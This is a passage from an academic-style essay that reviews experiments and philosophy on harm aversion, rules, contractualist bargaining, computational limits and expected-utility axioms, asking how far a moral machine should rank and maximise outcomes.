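| Destroy an acre of rainforest to feed 400 families | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| End a dying child's life support to save money for cancer research | 28.6% | 69.9% |
| Give $1 to the opposing political party so that one's own gets $2 | 35.1% | 67.5% |
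| Make a half-inch hole in the ozone layer to feed 3 million children | 21.6% | 61.5% |

The life-support result is striking because ending another child's life support saved less money when harm was unavoidable. Ending a second child's life support in that version saved an extra $49,200, while ending one child's in the avoidable version saved $60,000. The choice between political parties is a useful check on the hypothetical cases because it involved real donations, which the researchers would make for raffle winners.

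A fixed penalty per acre cannot explain the rainforest result, because the extra acre adds the same penalty in both versions. A priority ordering does worse, because it would always require destroying one acre rather than two, whereas most people chose two. A function with an additional penalty for doing any harm at all fits better. Suppose feeding a family is worth 1, each acre destroyed carries a penalty of 200, and destroying any rainforest adds a further 300. The penalty for the first acre is then 500, which outweighs feeding 400 families, but the penalty for the second is only 200, which does not. The as-if claim therefore holds here too, with one more term in the function.

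In a trolley experiment with 481 participants, a trolley was heading for eleven people, so somebody would die whatever the participants did. When they could push one person to save three or push nobody, 25.5% pushed. When they had to push either one person to save three or two people to save five, 38.6% pushed two, although pushing the second person saved only two more. The participants were evidently reluctant to become killers at all, which is an agent-relative concern. The size of the benefit also mattered, since 59.3% pushed two people when pushing one would save only two and pushing two would save five.

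Berman and Kupor suggest that people who have to break a principle want the violation to be worth it, much as investors put more money into a failing project to justify what they have already spent. If so, the pattern may be a mistake. A deontologist could defend it in the rainforest case by arguing that a ban on destroying rainforest does not distinguish between two options that both destroy some, so the choice depends on their benefits. This defence is much weaker in the life-support case, because the second child has a separate claim that ending the first child's life does not cancel.

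The last experiment concerned protected values, which are values that people say they would not trade for anything. Of 396 participants, 76.2% said that cutting down tropical rainforest was unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. All participants then considered destroying an acre to build four more water-treatment plants. Among those with this protected value, 42.0% accepted this when they could avoid all destruction and 67.1% when some destruction was unavoidable. The figures for everyone else were 68.4% and 74.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

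People with a protected value were therefore more reluctant than others to do the first harm, but many of them did not treat it as forbidden. Berman and Kupor cite earlier work by Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner in which some people accepted trade-offs on such values when pressed, and suggest that calling a value protected may express an unwillingness to bargain more than an absolute refusal. The compromises in the war dilemma also suggest this. A designer who relied on what these participants said about their values would give a machine a hard constraint, and the machine would then reject a choice that 42% of them made minutes later. But a designer who estimated how much the loss of an acre matters only from choices in which some destruction was unavoidable would underestimate how much people want to leave the forest untouched.

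## Habits, rules and agreements in human moral judgement

A function with enough terms can match a person's refusal to destroy a rainforest without showing how the person came to refuse. Few people have estimated what an acre is worth. They may recoil from the idea, remember a rule against it, or imagine what other people would say. A consequentialist can treat all of these as quick ways to find the best outcome, but people may be using them to find something else, such as terms that everyone affected could accept. In that case, a machine that predicted outcomes better than people do would be performing a different task from human moral judgement.

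### Learned aversion to acts

In 2013 Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each proposed that moral judgement relies on two systems that people also use for ordinary decisions. In *Models of morality*, Crockett (2013) describes a model-based system that builds a decision tree linking each action to its possible outcomes, then searches the tree for the action with the best results. This is close to an outcome-maximising procedure. The other system, which is model-free, stores a value for each action in each kind of situation, based on how that action turned out before, and does not look ahead.

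A standard rule for updating the stored value is

Q(new) = Q(old) + α(*r* − Q(old))

where Q is the value of the action, *r* is how good or bad the latest result was, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference in brackets is the prediction error. Suppose a child with no view about pushing (Q = 0) pushes a playmate, who cries. If *r* is −10 and α is 0.2, the new value is 0 + 0.2 × (−10 − 0) = −2. A second push with the same result lowers it to −3.6, and further ones bring it closer to −10. Eventually the child dislikes pushing people without having to think about the crying. Years later, on the footbridge, a push would save five lives, but the stored value comes from the playground and is still negative.

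Most people have never killed anyone, so the theory has to explain how they could have learned an aversion to it. Crockett suggests that they learn it by watching others, hearing their parents' warnings and imagining the results. A third system, the Pavlovian system, adds a reflex to hold back from anything that seems likely to be unpleasant. The values from all three systems add up, and people are more likely to choose an action with a higher total. A man dies whether he is pushed into the trolley's path or dropped into it through a trapdoor opened by a switch, but using the switch seems less bad because flipping switches hasn't made people cry in the past.

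Crockett uses the same reflex to explain why people object more to killing someone as a means than as a side effect. People tend to stop exploring a branch of the tree when they reach something awful. Suppose each life counts as 1, and everything from the awful event onwards gets half weight. If a switch sends the trolley onto a side track where it kills a man, his death and the rescue of the five are on separate branches, so the score is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If his body has to stop the trolley, the rescue comes after his death on the same branch, so the score is (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 2. Crockett raises the possibility that this distinction, which many philosophers defend as a moral principle, is a by-product of how people search.

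### Evidence that people dislike the act itself

If people store values for acts, they should be reluctant to perform a typically violent act even when they know it is harmless. Cushman and colleagues tested this in 2012 by having volunteers shoot an unloaded fake gun at a consenting experimenter and hit a rubber hand with a hammer. The volunteers had stronger physical stress reactions than when they watched someone else do these things or when they did something equally strenuous, such as hitting a block of wood.

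Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman's *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?* (2014) tested whether this aversion predicts moral judgement. Participants rated how upset they would be by performing harmless acts, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a retractable stage knife, and by witnessing suffering, such as someone stepping on broken glass. They also judged how wrong it was to harm one person to save several. The table gives the correlations between these judgements and each kind of aversion.

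| Experiment | Participants | Aversion to the act | Aversion to suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both questionnaires in one session | 330 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Dilemmas judged two to three years earlier | 93 | 0.31 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Separate groups for acts and suffering | 73 in each | 0.49 | 0.15 (not significant) |

The second and third experiments are more informative because people could less easily adjust one set of answers to fit the other. Even so, a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in people's judgements. In a later experiment, Miller and colleagues varied both how unpleasant the act was and how much suffering it would cause. Each had a large effect of its own, so people respond to outcomes as well as to acts.

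People also seem to rely more on stored values when other people's welfare is at stake. In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) found that volunteers used model-free learning more when learning to avoid harming others than when learning to avoid harming themselves.

A stored value summarises past outcomes, so a consequentialist can describe this kind of aversion as a forecast that takes little computation. The stage knife counts against that description, because people dislike using it even when they have a better forecast that nobody will get hurt. But how people acquired an aversion does not settle whether the act is wrong. A child may learn by reward and punishment that 7 + 5 = 12, and it is still true. The theory also explains only part of what deontologists mean. Burr and Keeling, in *Building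 machines that learn and think about morality*, warn against assuming that the contrast between habit and deliberation corresponds neatly to the one between model-free and model-based learning. For example, a judge can spend weeks working out what a duty requires without relying on habit or forecasting anybody's welfare.

### Learning when to trust a rule

People can also learn how far to rely on rules in general. In the play *Terror*, a fighter pilot disobeys orders and shoots down a hijacked plane with 164 people on board because it is heading for a stadium of 70,000. The audience votes on whether the pilot is guilty, and about 36% of spectators have voted that he is. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) suggests that such a story teaches people about cost–benefit reasoning in general as well as about the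 specific act of shooting down a plane.

To test this idea, they ran four experiments with 2,328 people. In a series of dilemmas, each participant chose between following a moral rule and taking the option that looked better on a simple count of costs and benefits, and saw the consequences of each choice before making the next. In the first experiment, the cost–benefit option always turned out well for one group and badly for the other. Over 13 choices, the share choosing it rose from 51.8% to 68.2% in the first group and fell from 55.7% to 44.3% in the second. Many participants seemed to apply the update rule above to whole strategies, with Q as the value of following rules or of weighing costs and benefits. What they learned also affected later decisions about donating to charity.

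These people treated rules partly as tools, and used them less when they worked badly. But almost a third of the first group still followed the rule on the last choice, although doing so always had bad results. They may have needed more than 13 examples to outweigh a lifetime of experience, or they may have thought the rule was binding whatever the results. In this model, *r* is a person's own judgement of whether the decision was right, which need not depend only on the outcome. For example, a woman who keeps a promise to her own disadvantage, and still thinks she was right to keep it, will not learn to break the next one.

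### What if everybody did that?

Many people think it is wrong not to vote, although a single vote almost never changes the result of a national election. When asked why, they often reply, "What if everybody did that?" Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, call this reasoning "universalization". Taken literally, the question would make it wrong to be a dentist, since society would collapse if everyone became one. Levine and colleagues therefore take it to mean "What if everyone felt free to do that?" Everyone can feel free to become a dentist without causing harm, because few people want to.

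In their main experiment, 20 people on holiday are fishing in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. The lake can withstand a few people using the hook, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. One of the 20, John, wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version the others do not want to use it, while in the other they would all like to but have decided not to because they are worried about the fish. John's use of the hook would do no damage in either version, yet 76% of participants thought it was acceptable for him to use it in the first and only 44% in the second (608 people in total).

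A second experiment, with 250 people, tested whether participants were only following the others' example. In every scenario, everyone else avoided the hook out of commitment to traditional fishing, and only the danger to the fish varied. When no number of hooks could harm the fish, 93% thought John could use one, compared with 51% when too many hooks would wipe them out.

The researchers' formula for the probability that someone finds the act acceptable is

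P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(*n*)) + β))

Here U(*n*) is the total welfare if everyone who wants to do the act does it, and U(0) is the total if nobody does. τ is how strongly the difference between them affects the judgement, and β is a general tendency to disapprove. Suppose τ is 0.5 and β and U(0) are both 0. If only John wants the hook and his extra fish are worth 1, P is about 0.62. If everyone wants it and the total would be −4, P falls to about 0.12. John will be the only one using the hook in both cases, so an outcome-maximising procedure would compare U(1) with U(0) and let him use it each time.

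Only some people reason this way. When 350 participants judged the hook with six different numbers of people interested in using it, 55% always accepted it, 18% never did, and 27% changed their answer, mostly at the number where the fish would start to suffer. The researchers had excluded another 350 recruits who failed questions about the story, such as whether others would copy John. In a version for children aged 4 to 11, about taking a stone from a path, 79% of those who heard two stories gave the same answer to both. Of the rest, 26 changed their answer in the direction that universalization predicts and 11 in the opposite direction.

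A simpler explanation could also account for the results, which is that John is taking advantage of the others. He benefits from their restraint when they would all like more fish but hold back, whereas he takes nothing from them when they do not want the hook or when it cannot harm the fish. Of the participants, 86% found "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" a convincing explanation, but 56% also accepted that John's behaviour was unfair. The experiments show that people respond to more than the actual outcome, but do not clearly separate a concern for good rules from a concern for fairness.

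### Imagined agreements

Fairness is central to contractualism. In *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, Le Pargneux (2025) reviews evidence that ordinary people reason in contractualist ways. One of these is virtual bargaining, in which people work out what everyone affected would agree to if they could negotiate. They don't need to imagine a conversation to do this, just as two people carrying a sofa can settle who walks backwards without speaking.

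*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) uses a deliberately strange story in which a stranger offers a man called Hank a large sum, such as $1 million, to paint his neighbour's house blue without asking the neighbour. According to Le Pargneux, a substantial share of participants thought Hank could accept if the money was enough to compensate the neighbour. They were more willing to let him break the property rule when the neighbour was a reasonable person who would probably have agreed. They also thought it better for Hank to compensate the neighbour than to give the money to charity, even though a charity might do more good with it.

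Trujillo and colleagues varied the amount at stake in the same dilemma. They estimated that about a third of people always applied the property rule and a third always imagined a bargain. The remaining third used the rule when little was at stake and imagined a bargain when there was more to gain.

Judgements were similar when the stakes were real. Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun ran five online experiments with 3,636 people, some of which used a lottery. A player could destroy another player's ticket without permission to receive extra tickets. Participants could recommend leaving the ticket alone, or destroying it and then keeping the extra tickets, donating tickets of higher value to a third player, or sharing the extra tickets with the player who lost one. Most thought that destroying the ticket and sharing was morally best. This counts against both a strict property rule and simply maximising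 total value as accounts of their judgements.

Young children also seem to understand that agreement can release someone from an obligation. In a study by Kachel and colleagues, three- and five-year-olds agreed to play a game with a puppet. The puppet later left in every version of the study, but the children protested least when it had asked their permission and they had given it. Losing a playmate therefore cannot by itself explain the difference.

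To predict what people would agree to, researchers often use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed. It chooses the outcome that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

where *u* is what each person gets from a deal and *d* is what each would get without one. Suppose Ann and Ben can save £10 between them by sharing a taxi. If they don't, Ann saves nothing, but Ben can save £4 by sharing with someone else. If Ann's share is *x*, the product is *x* × (10 − *x* − 4), which is highest when *x* is 3. Ann gets £3 and Ben gets £7. The total is £10 however they divide it, so a procedure that maximised the total would be indifferent between the divisions.

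The evolutionary theorist Jean-Baptiste André and his colleagues argue that the moral sense evolved to help people find solutions of this kind, because those who treated their partners fairly were more likely to find partners again. In line with this, Le Pargneux and Cushman found that moral judgements favour the stronger bargainer. In their 12 scenarios, one of two people had to accept something unpleasant for both to benefit, such as being dropped off second from a shared taxi. Across five experiments, participants were more willing to let the person with more bargaining power refuse.

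This result is uncomfortable for some contractualists. John Rawls tried to remove bargaining power by imagining that people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. Harsanyi's impartial observer is in a similar position and maximises a sum of utilities. What counts as an agreement therefore depends heavily on what the parties know and what they can threaten.

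Virtual bargaining also resembles an outcome-maximising procedure, because Nash's solution gives each outcome a number and chooses the outcome with the highest. The number is the product of the two people's gains from the deal, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum, log(*u*₁ − *d*₁) + log(*u*₂ − *d*₂). This score is not a measure of welfare, however, because it depends on what each person could have had without the deal. The same division of £10 can therefore score well for one pair of people and badly for another.

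### Rules as cheap negotiations

In *Resource rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024) combine habits, rules and calculations in one theory. They argue that the ideal moral judgement is the one rational people would reach by negotiating. Real negotiation takes too long for most purposes, so people use quicker methods that usually lead to a similar result. They can imagine a bargain, ask what would happen if everybody felt free to do the same, weigh costs and benefits, or follow a rule that has worked before. For example, if a company has a rule that reports are due by five on Friday, the staff don't have to discuss every report. If an employee's wife goes into labour that afternoon, everyone can see that his manager would have agreed to an exception.

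The theory explains why people make exceptions to rules, which is hard to explain if a rule is only a stored aversion. But Lieder, Cheung and Maier point out in *What is Morality for?* that rival moral theories can be combined with limited mental resources in the same way. If the ideal were the greatest total welfare, people would still need rules, habits and rough estimates to approach it. People's use of a mixture of methods is therefore no evidence that they are aiming at agreement.

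### Why exact calculation is out of reach

Both theories assume that people cannot compute the ideal directly. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, shows why with the example of a salad bar. Pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes may each be delicious but horrible together, so a customer looking for the best salad can't judge ingredients one at a time and has to consider every combination. With *n* ingredients there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible salads. For 30 ingredients that is 1,073,741,823, which would take about 34 years to consider at one salad per second.

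A health minister choosing among 30 measures that affect one another has the same difficulty. A computer that evaluated a billion combinations per second could get through every combination of 30 measures in about a second, but 50 measures would take 13 days and 60 about 37 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more measures in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. Uncertainty, or other agents who respond to the minister's choices, would make the problem harder.

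Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. His conclusion does not favour rules over outcomes, since he finds similar difficulties in deontology and virtue ethics. Working out what a large set of general rules implies can be as hard as searching for the best plan, and for some logical systems no method is guaranteed to give an answer. His conclusion is also limited to exact answers in the hardest cases. A dispatcher with three ambulances can compare every option, and a good approximation may be enough for larger problems.

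Kanwal and colleagues describe how an agent with limited resources usually has to trade breadth against depth. Breadth is the number of people or groups the agent considers separately, plus the number of direct influences between them. Ten people who all affect one another give a breadth of 10 + 90 = 100, and twenty give 20 + 380 = 400. Depth is the number of steps ahead that the agent looks. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before and welfare stays constant, an agent that considers only the present and the next ten steps ignores about 31% of the total value. Two officials with the same values might therefore disagree about a dam because one considered more villages and the other considered more decades.

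Kanwal and colleagues measure a strategy by its regret, the expected loss compared with an agent that has no limits. They infer that machines should not simply imitate human judgements, because they would then inherit human limits. They recommend that machines with more resources consider more people and look further ahead. This is good advice if human rules approximate the total the machine calculates. But if people are approximating an agreement, a machine that follows this advice could move further from what people want while its measured regret kept falling.

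### The standard and the method

Consequentialists have long distinguished the standard for right action from the method of deciding what to do. Mill compared moral rules to the tables in a nautical almanac, which sailors take to sea already calculated. Sidgwick added that universal happiness can be the ultimate standard even if people often do more good by acting from other motives, such as affection.

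R. M. Hare developed this into a two-level theory in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they learned while growing up. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and to decide what to do when they conflict. Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no bias who would need only the critical level. If Stenseke is right, no machine can be an archangel either, and even a very capable one will need something like the intuitive level.

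In 1984, Peter Railton described a husband, Juan, who looks after his wife out of love, without asking whether this maximises welfare. Railton argued that Juan can still be a consequentialist, provided he would change how he lives if he came to think it morally indefensible. Some philosophers, called global consequentialists, apply the consequentialist standard directly to motives and character as well as to acts. Thornley, in *Is Global Consequentialism More Expressive Than Act Consequentialism?*, reports that one reason for this view is that act consequentialism seems to leave open what kind of person one ought to be.

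If rules are only a method of deciding, the case for each rule depends on who follows it. People may do best with a strict rule against lying because they misjudge when a lie would help. A machine that judged this better would have less reason to keep the rule, but if it dropped the rule, people would have less reason to believe what the machine told them.

According to Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, set out in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one with the greatest expected value if nearly everyone in each new generation accepted it, with some extra weight for the worst-off. The effort of teaching the code counts against it, so the rules have to be fairly simple. A rule-consequentialist could therefore condemn John's fishing hook even though it harms nobody. Critics ask why someone who cares about outcomes should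 follow a rule when breaking it would do more good. Hooker replies that his theory doesn't start from a duty to maximise the good, and that its main support is how well it fits our considered moral convictions.

The philosopher Liam Murphy objects to treating morality as imaginary law-making. Legislators can reasonably consider a law's effects because enforcement makes most people comply. Nobody enforces moral principles this way, so Murphy sees no reason to assume any particular level of acceptance for a principle, or to care what would happen if people accepted it. John, for example, knows that the other 19 will not use the hook.

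### Parfit's convergence claim

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of deontology, consequentialism and contractualism lead to the same principles. He compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain from different sides.

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept.
2. The only such principles are those whose universal acceptance would make things go best.
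3. These are also the principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

Much depends on the second step, and it is unclear why a woman could rationally choose the best principles if they would lead to her death. Parfit answered that the good they would do for others would give her enough reason to choose them, though she would also have enough reason to choose differently. The third step conflicts with Scanlon's method of comparing complaints one person at a time. It seems she could reasonably reject a principle that would let her die to spare a billion people a migraine, however large the total benefit.

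Theories can also support the same verdicts for different reasons. Suikkanen, in *Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism and Scanlon's Contractualism*, distinguishes the deep structural differences between the two theories from the more superficial differences in how Hooker and Scanlon formulate them. Murphy accepts that the two theories in a sense converge, but thinks they converge on the wrong view. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, still finds it appealing to base morality on what we can justify to others, but writes that developing this idea into a specific theory may have been a mistake.

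Even if Parfit is right, his argument does not support an outcome-maximising procedure for choosing actions. The theories converge on the principles that are best for everyone to accept, and following these principles can require an act with worse results than another available act. A machine would have to maximise once, to choose a set of rules, and then keep to those rules.

### Telling welfare from agreement

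Evidence about what people are approximating has to come from cases in which the greatest total welfare and an agreement lead to different answers.

| Case | Greatest total welfare | Agreement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hank is paid to repaint his neighbour's house | Spend the money where it does most good | Compensate the neighbour | People preferred compensation |
| One of two people must do an unpleasant task | Whoever minds it least | Favour the one with more bargaining power | Judgements favoured the stronger bargainer |
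| A policy harms animals or future generations | Their welfare counts directly | They cannot bargain for themselves | People make moral judgements about both |

The first two cases favour agreement, but the third is a problem for it. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that Levine, Chater and colleagues underestimate how many ordinary judgements are like the third. They could reply that people imagine a representative negotiating for animals or the unborn. But this representative would have nothing to offer or threaten, so the result would depend entirely on how much the other side already cared about those being represented.

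A consequentialist can explain the first case in a similar way. If people could alter each other's houses and give the proceeds to charity, nobody's property would be safe, so a rule that owners must receive compensation may increase welfare in the long run. A single verdict will rarely settle which side is right, because both sides can add a rule that explains it.

A better test would measure how judgements change when people have more time, more information or more at stake. Both theories treat quick judgements as approximations, so better conditions should bring people closer to what they are aiming at. Researchers could use cases in which the best total and the best bargain differ, and check which one people move towards. Trujillo's result is a start, since about a third of people moved from a rule to a bargain as the stakes rose. But *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational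 contractualism* (2026) argues that computing capacity alone does not determine which method people use, and that habits can persist even when people can deliberate. If so, some people might not move towards either answer, and extra thinking time would not reveal a single goal that a machine could pursue on their behalf.

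## Whether good judgement must rank every option

An outcome-maximising procedure gives every option a number, so it can compare any two, and it always chooses the option with the highest number. People often seem to do neither. A student may be unable to rank a career in teaching against one in surgery. A woman who gives a tenth of her income to charity may agree that giving a fifth would be better, but see no duty to do it. If both are mistaken, they may be maximisers who stopped too early. But if neither is mistaken, good judgement is a different kind of process from maximising, because it can leave some options unranked and doesn't always require the best one.

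### The axioms of expected utility

The usual argument that they are making mistakes starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The theorem assumes four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities.

1. **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y in the agent's eyes, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
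3. **Independence:** an agent who prefers X to Y also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y, as long as the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases.
4. **Continuity:** if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. The name has no connection with the claim that human judgement resembles a maximising procedure.

Agents who satisfy all four axioms choose as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function, and no other agents do. We can find the function by offering gambles. Suppose a patient prefers full health to deafness and deafness to death, and we set the utility of health at 1 and of death at 0. If she finds certain deafness exactly as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of health and a 10% chance of death, deafness has a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

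This works only if such a point exists. Someone who would accept no risk of death to avoid deafness violates the fourth axiom, as an absolutist about killing does. Another patient might gamble at 97% and refuse at 80%, but have no settled preference anywhere in between. Her preferences violate completeness, and no single number represents how bad she thinks deafness is.

### Money pumps

The theorem does not show that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms. Philosophers often defend the axioms with money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent worse off by her own standards. Suppose a collector owns painting A but prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, each strongly enough to pay £10 to swap. A dealer swaps her A for B, then B for C, then C for A. She now owns A again but has £30 less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

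Some writers on AI safety have cited "coherence theorems" as proof that any sufficiently capable machine will maximise expected utility, because any other machine would be open to such losses. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem contains nothing about losing money. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. A follow-up, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, stated the writers' claim more precisely and proved that it is false in general.

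The philosopher Adam Bales has raised further difficulties. One is that the closest thing to a money pump for the fourth axiom involves no sure loss. A man who will not tolerate any chance of some disaster would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of it, and also to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. This may be excessive, but each payment removes a risk he wants to avoid.

Bales also points out that a utility function can describe even the collector's choices, provided she values owning B on Monday, C on Tuesday and A on Wednesday. The money pump argument is therefore persuasive only if we already think the day of the week should not matter to her.

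### Neither better, worse nor equal

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. The small-improvement test can show that a student who cannot choose between teaching and surgery does not think them equally good. If she did, a slightly higher salary for teaching would make her prefer it, so the test is whether she still cannot choose after the salary is raised.

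1. The student judges that neither career is better than the other.
2. An extra £500 a year would make the teaching job better than it was.
3. Even with the extra £500, teaching would not be better than surgery.

If the two careers were equal, anything better than the original teaching job would also be better than surgery. If both scored 70, a pay rise worth 0.1 would raise teaching to 70.1 and put it ahead of surgery. The student denies that the better-paid teaching job is better than surgery, so no single score for each career can fit all three judgements. Thornley contrasts such cases with a choice between two pots of ten dollar bills, where adding one more bill to either pot would make it the better choice.

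Philosophers disagree about why small improvements sometimes make no difference. Raz thought that the student could reasonably choose either option. Ruth Chang holds that the careers are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her best-known argument starts from the claim that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is the more creative artist. She then considers a line of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo and gets slightly worse at each step, ending with a hopeless one. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor because he is clearly better. Chang thinks that one small step along the line could not turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Arguments from many small steps need care, however, because the same reasoning would show that a single grain of sand is a heap. John Broome prefers to say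 that it is vague which option is better.

A simpler explanation is that one career is better and the student does not know which. This is plausible for careers, because nobody can try both lives before choosing. It is less plausible for someone who has just tasted a coffee and a tea, likes neither more, and would still have no preference if the coffee were slightly more fragrant.

If the student is merely ignorant, a machine with better forecasts could find the ranking she lacks. But if Raz or Chang is right, no such ranking exists, so any complete ranking the machine produced would be partly arbitrary.

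A designer can still represent the gap in the ranking by using more than one utility function. Suppose teaching scores 10 on a function that emphasises time with family and 6 on one that emphasises skill, while surgery scores 6 and 10. If one option is better than another only when it scores higher on both functions, neither career is better. A pay rise that adds 0.1 to both of teaching's scores makes teaching better than it was before, but still not better than surgery. The as-if claim then holds in a weaker form, with a set of functions that sometimes doesn't identify a single best option.

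Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that in moral decisions there may often be no single best choice, even though some choices are worse than others. He criticises Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who treat unwanted variation between judges as "noise" that algorithms could reduce. They regard a bail decision mainly as a prediction of whether the accused will flee or reoffend. Tasioulas replies that the gravity of the charge and the effect on the accused's dependants also matter, and that there may be several reasonable ways to balance these considerations, so two judges who decide differently might both be right.

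That is little comfort to the defendant who gets the harsher decision, and Tasioulas accepts that treating like cases alike is a competing value. But although a machine that always made the same choice would be consistent, this would not show that the other reasonable choices were wrong. The consistent answers in the war dilemma also do not show that people rank every option, because GARP counts an arbitrary choice as a preference.

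### Whether gaps in a ranking cost anything

Chang also suggested a money-pump argument that preferences should be complete. Suppose a woman owns a Fabergé egg and a dollar, and has no preference between her long-lost wedding album and the egg, with or without the dollar. A dealer offers her the album for the egg and the dollar, and she accepts. He then offers her the egg alone for the album, and she accepts again, leaving her with the egg but without the dollar.

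Thornley replies that nothing in her preferences forces her to make both trades. She can adopt a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. So once she has given up the egg and the dollar, she would keep the album. The policy never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. If every later option were worse than something available at the start, she would have foreseen this and not begun trading.

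The policy makes her choices depend on her past. Two women with identical albums and tastes might respond differently to the same offer because one of them used to own the egg and the dollar. The policy therefore departs from outcome-maximising procedures, which normally consider only future outcomes, but it is hardly irrational.

John Wentworth and David Lorell defend completeness in *Why Not Subagents?*. They argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better, even by those preferences, if it commits to a more complete set. Suppose the woman starts with only the egg and refuses any trade that doesn't improve on what she has in every respect she cares about. She turns down the album, so the dealer never makes his next offer, which would have been to take back the album and give her the egg and a dollar. She would have done better to commit to the first trade in advance, as if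 she preferred the album to the egg.

Sami Petersen answers in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with theorems showing that agents with incomplete preferences need not choose dominated strategies. The woman can see in advance that two trades lead to the egg and a dollar, and make both without deciding that the album is better than the egg. A commenter on the paper objected that she still completes her preferences, only earlier, when she picks a plan. The objection is partly right, because once she has a plan, her later choices are as definite as a maximiser's. But the plan settles only how she responds to the offers it covers, and she could just as reasonably have planned to stop at the album.

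Risk creates a different problem for people with gaps, one that people with complete preferences never face. A coin toss has decided which of two sealed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone has taped a dollar to the left-hand box. Whichever way the coin landed, the woman has no preference between the contents of the left box plus the dollar and the contents of the right box. Yet the left box gives her the same chances of the egg and the album as the right box, plus a dollar in either case, so by the principle of stochastic dominance, rationality requires her to prefer it. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, examine how that principle applies to people like her. Taking the dollar seems sensible, but it means accepting that she should prefer the left box even though she would have no preference if she knew what was in each.

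Bales doubts that capable agents would remove every such weakness even if they could. A dealer has to know about a gap to exploit it, and real swindlers mostly rely on lies and threats, which the axioms don't protect against. Making every preference consistent also takes computing effort that an agent could use for something else. Company boards survive fierce competition although they decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If three directors rank three plans as XYZ, YZX and ZXY, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Bales concludes that pressure to avoid losses may bring advanced machines closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet, without making them do it everywhere.

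### Good enough, and more than duty

A person who can rank every option may still see no need to take the best one. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for accepting the first option that is good enough. His reason was that searching takes time and resources, which a maximiser can easily accept. Suppose a man has an offer of £400,000 for his house. Waiting a month would cost him £3,000 and bring a 20% chance of an offer of £410,000, with the first offer still open. The expected gain from waiting is 0.2 × £10,000 = £2,000, which is less than the £3,000 cost, so he does best to sell now.

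In the 1980s Michael Slote defended a bolder kind of satisficing. He argued that people may reasonably choose what is good enough even when they know they could have something better without giving anything up. A man who has had a satisfying lunch may decline a free snack he would enjoy, just because he is content.

Maximisers usually answer that the man who declines the snack must value moderation or expect to regret eating it, so declining is his best option. But it seems possible that he turns down something he would be better off having, as Slote describes, and few of us would call him irrational. Satisficing is much harder to defend when somebody else bears the loss. For example, a doctor who prescribes an adequate drug when a better one is available at the same price treats the patient badly.

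The philosopher Ben Bradley objected that satisficing consequentialism even permits people to prevent good outcomes. Suppose ten people are about to escape from a fire, and eight survivors would count as good enough. A man who locks a door so that only eight get out has still brought about an acceptable result. Satisficing consequentialists could condemn him only by adding a constraint against harming people or by returning to maximising.

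Supererogatory acts, which are good but beyond what duty requires, are a more serious challenge. In 1958 J. O. Urmson gave the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. If only the best act is right, he merely did his duty, and any comrade who could have done the same but held back did wrong. Some consequentialists accept this and think morality is far more demanding than most people believe. Others say that the comrades acted wrongly but that blaming them would do no good. Alastair Norcross keeps the ranking but drops the idea of duty, so that acts are only better or worse than one another and no one is required to choose the best.

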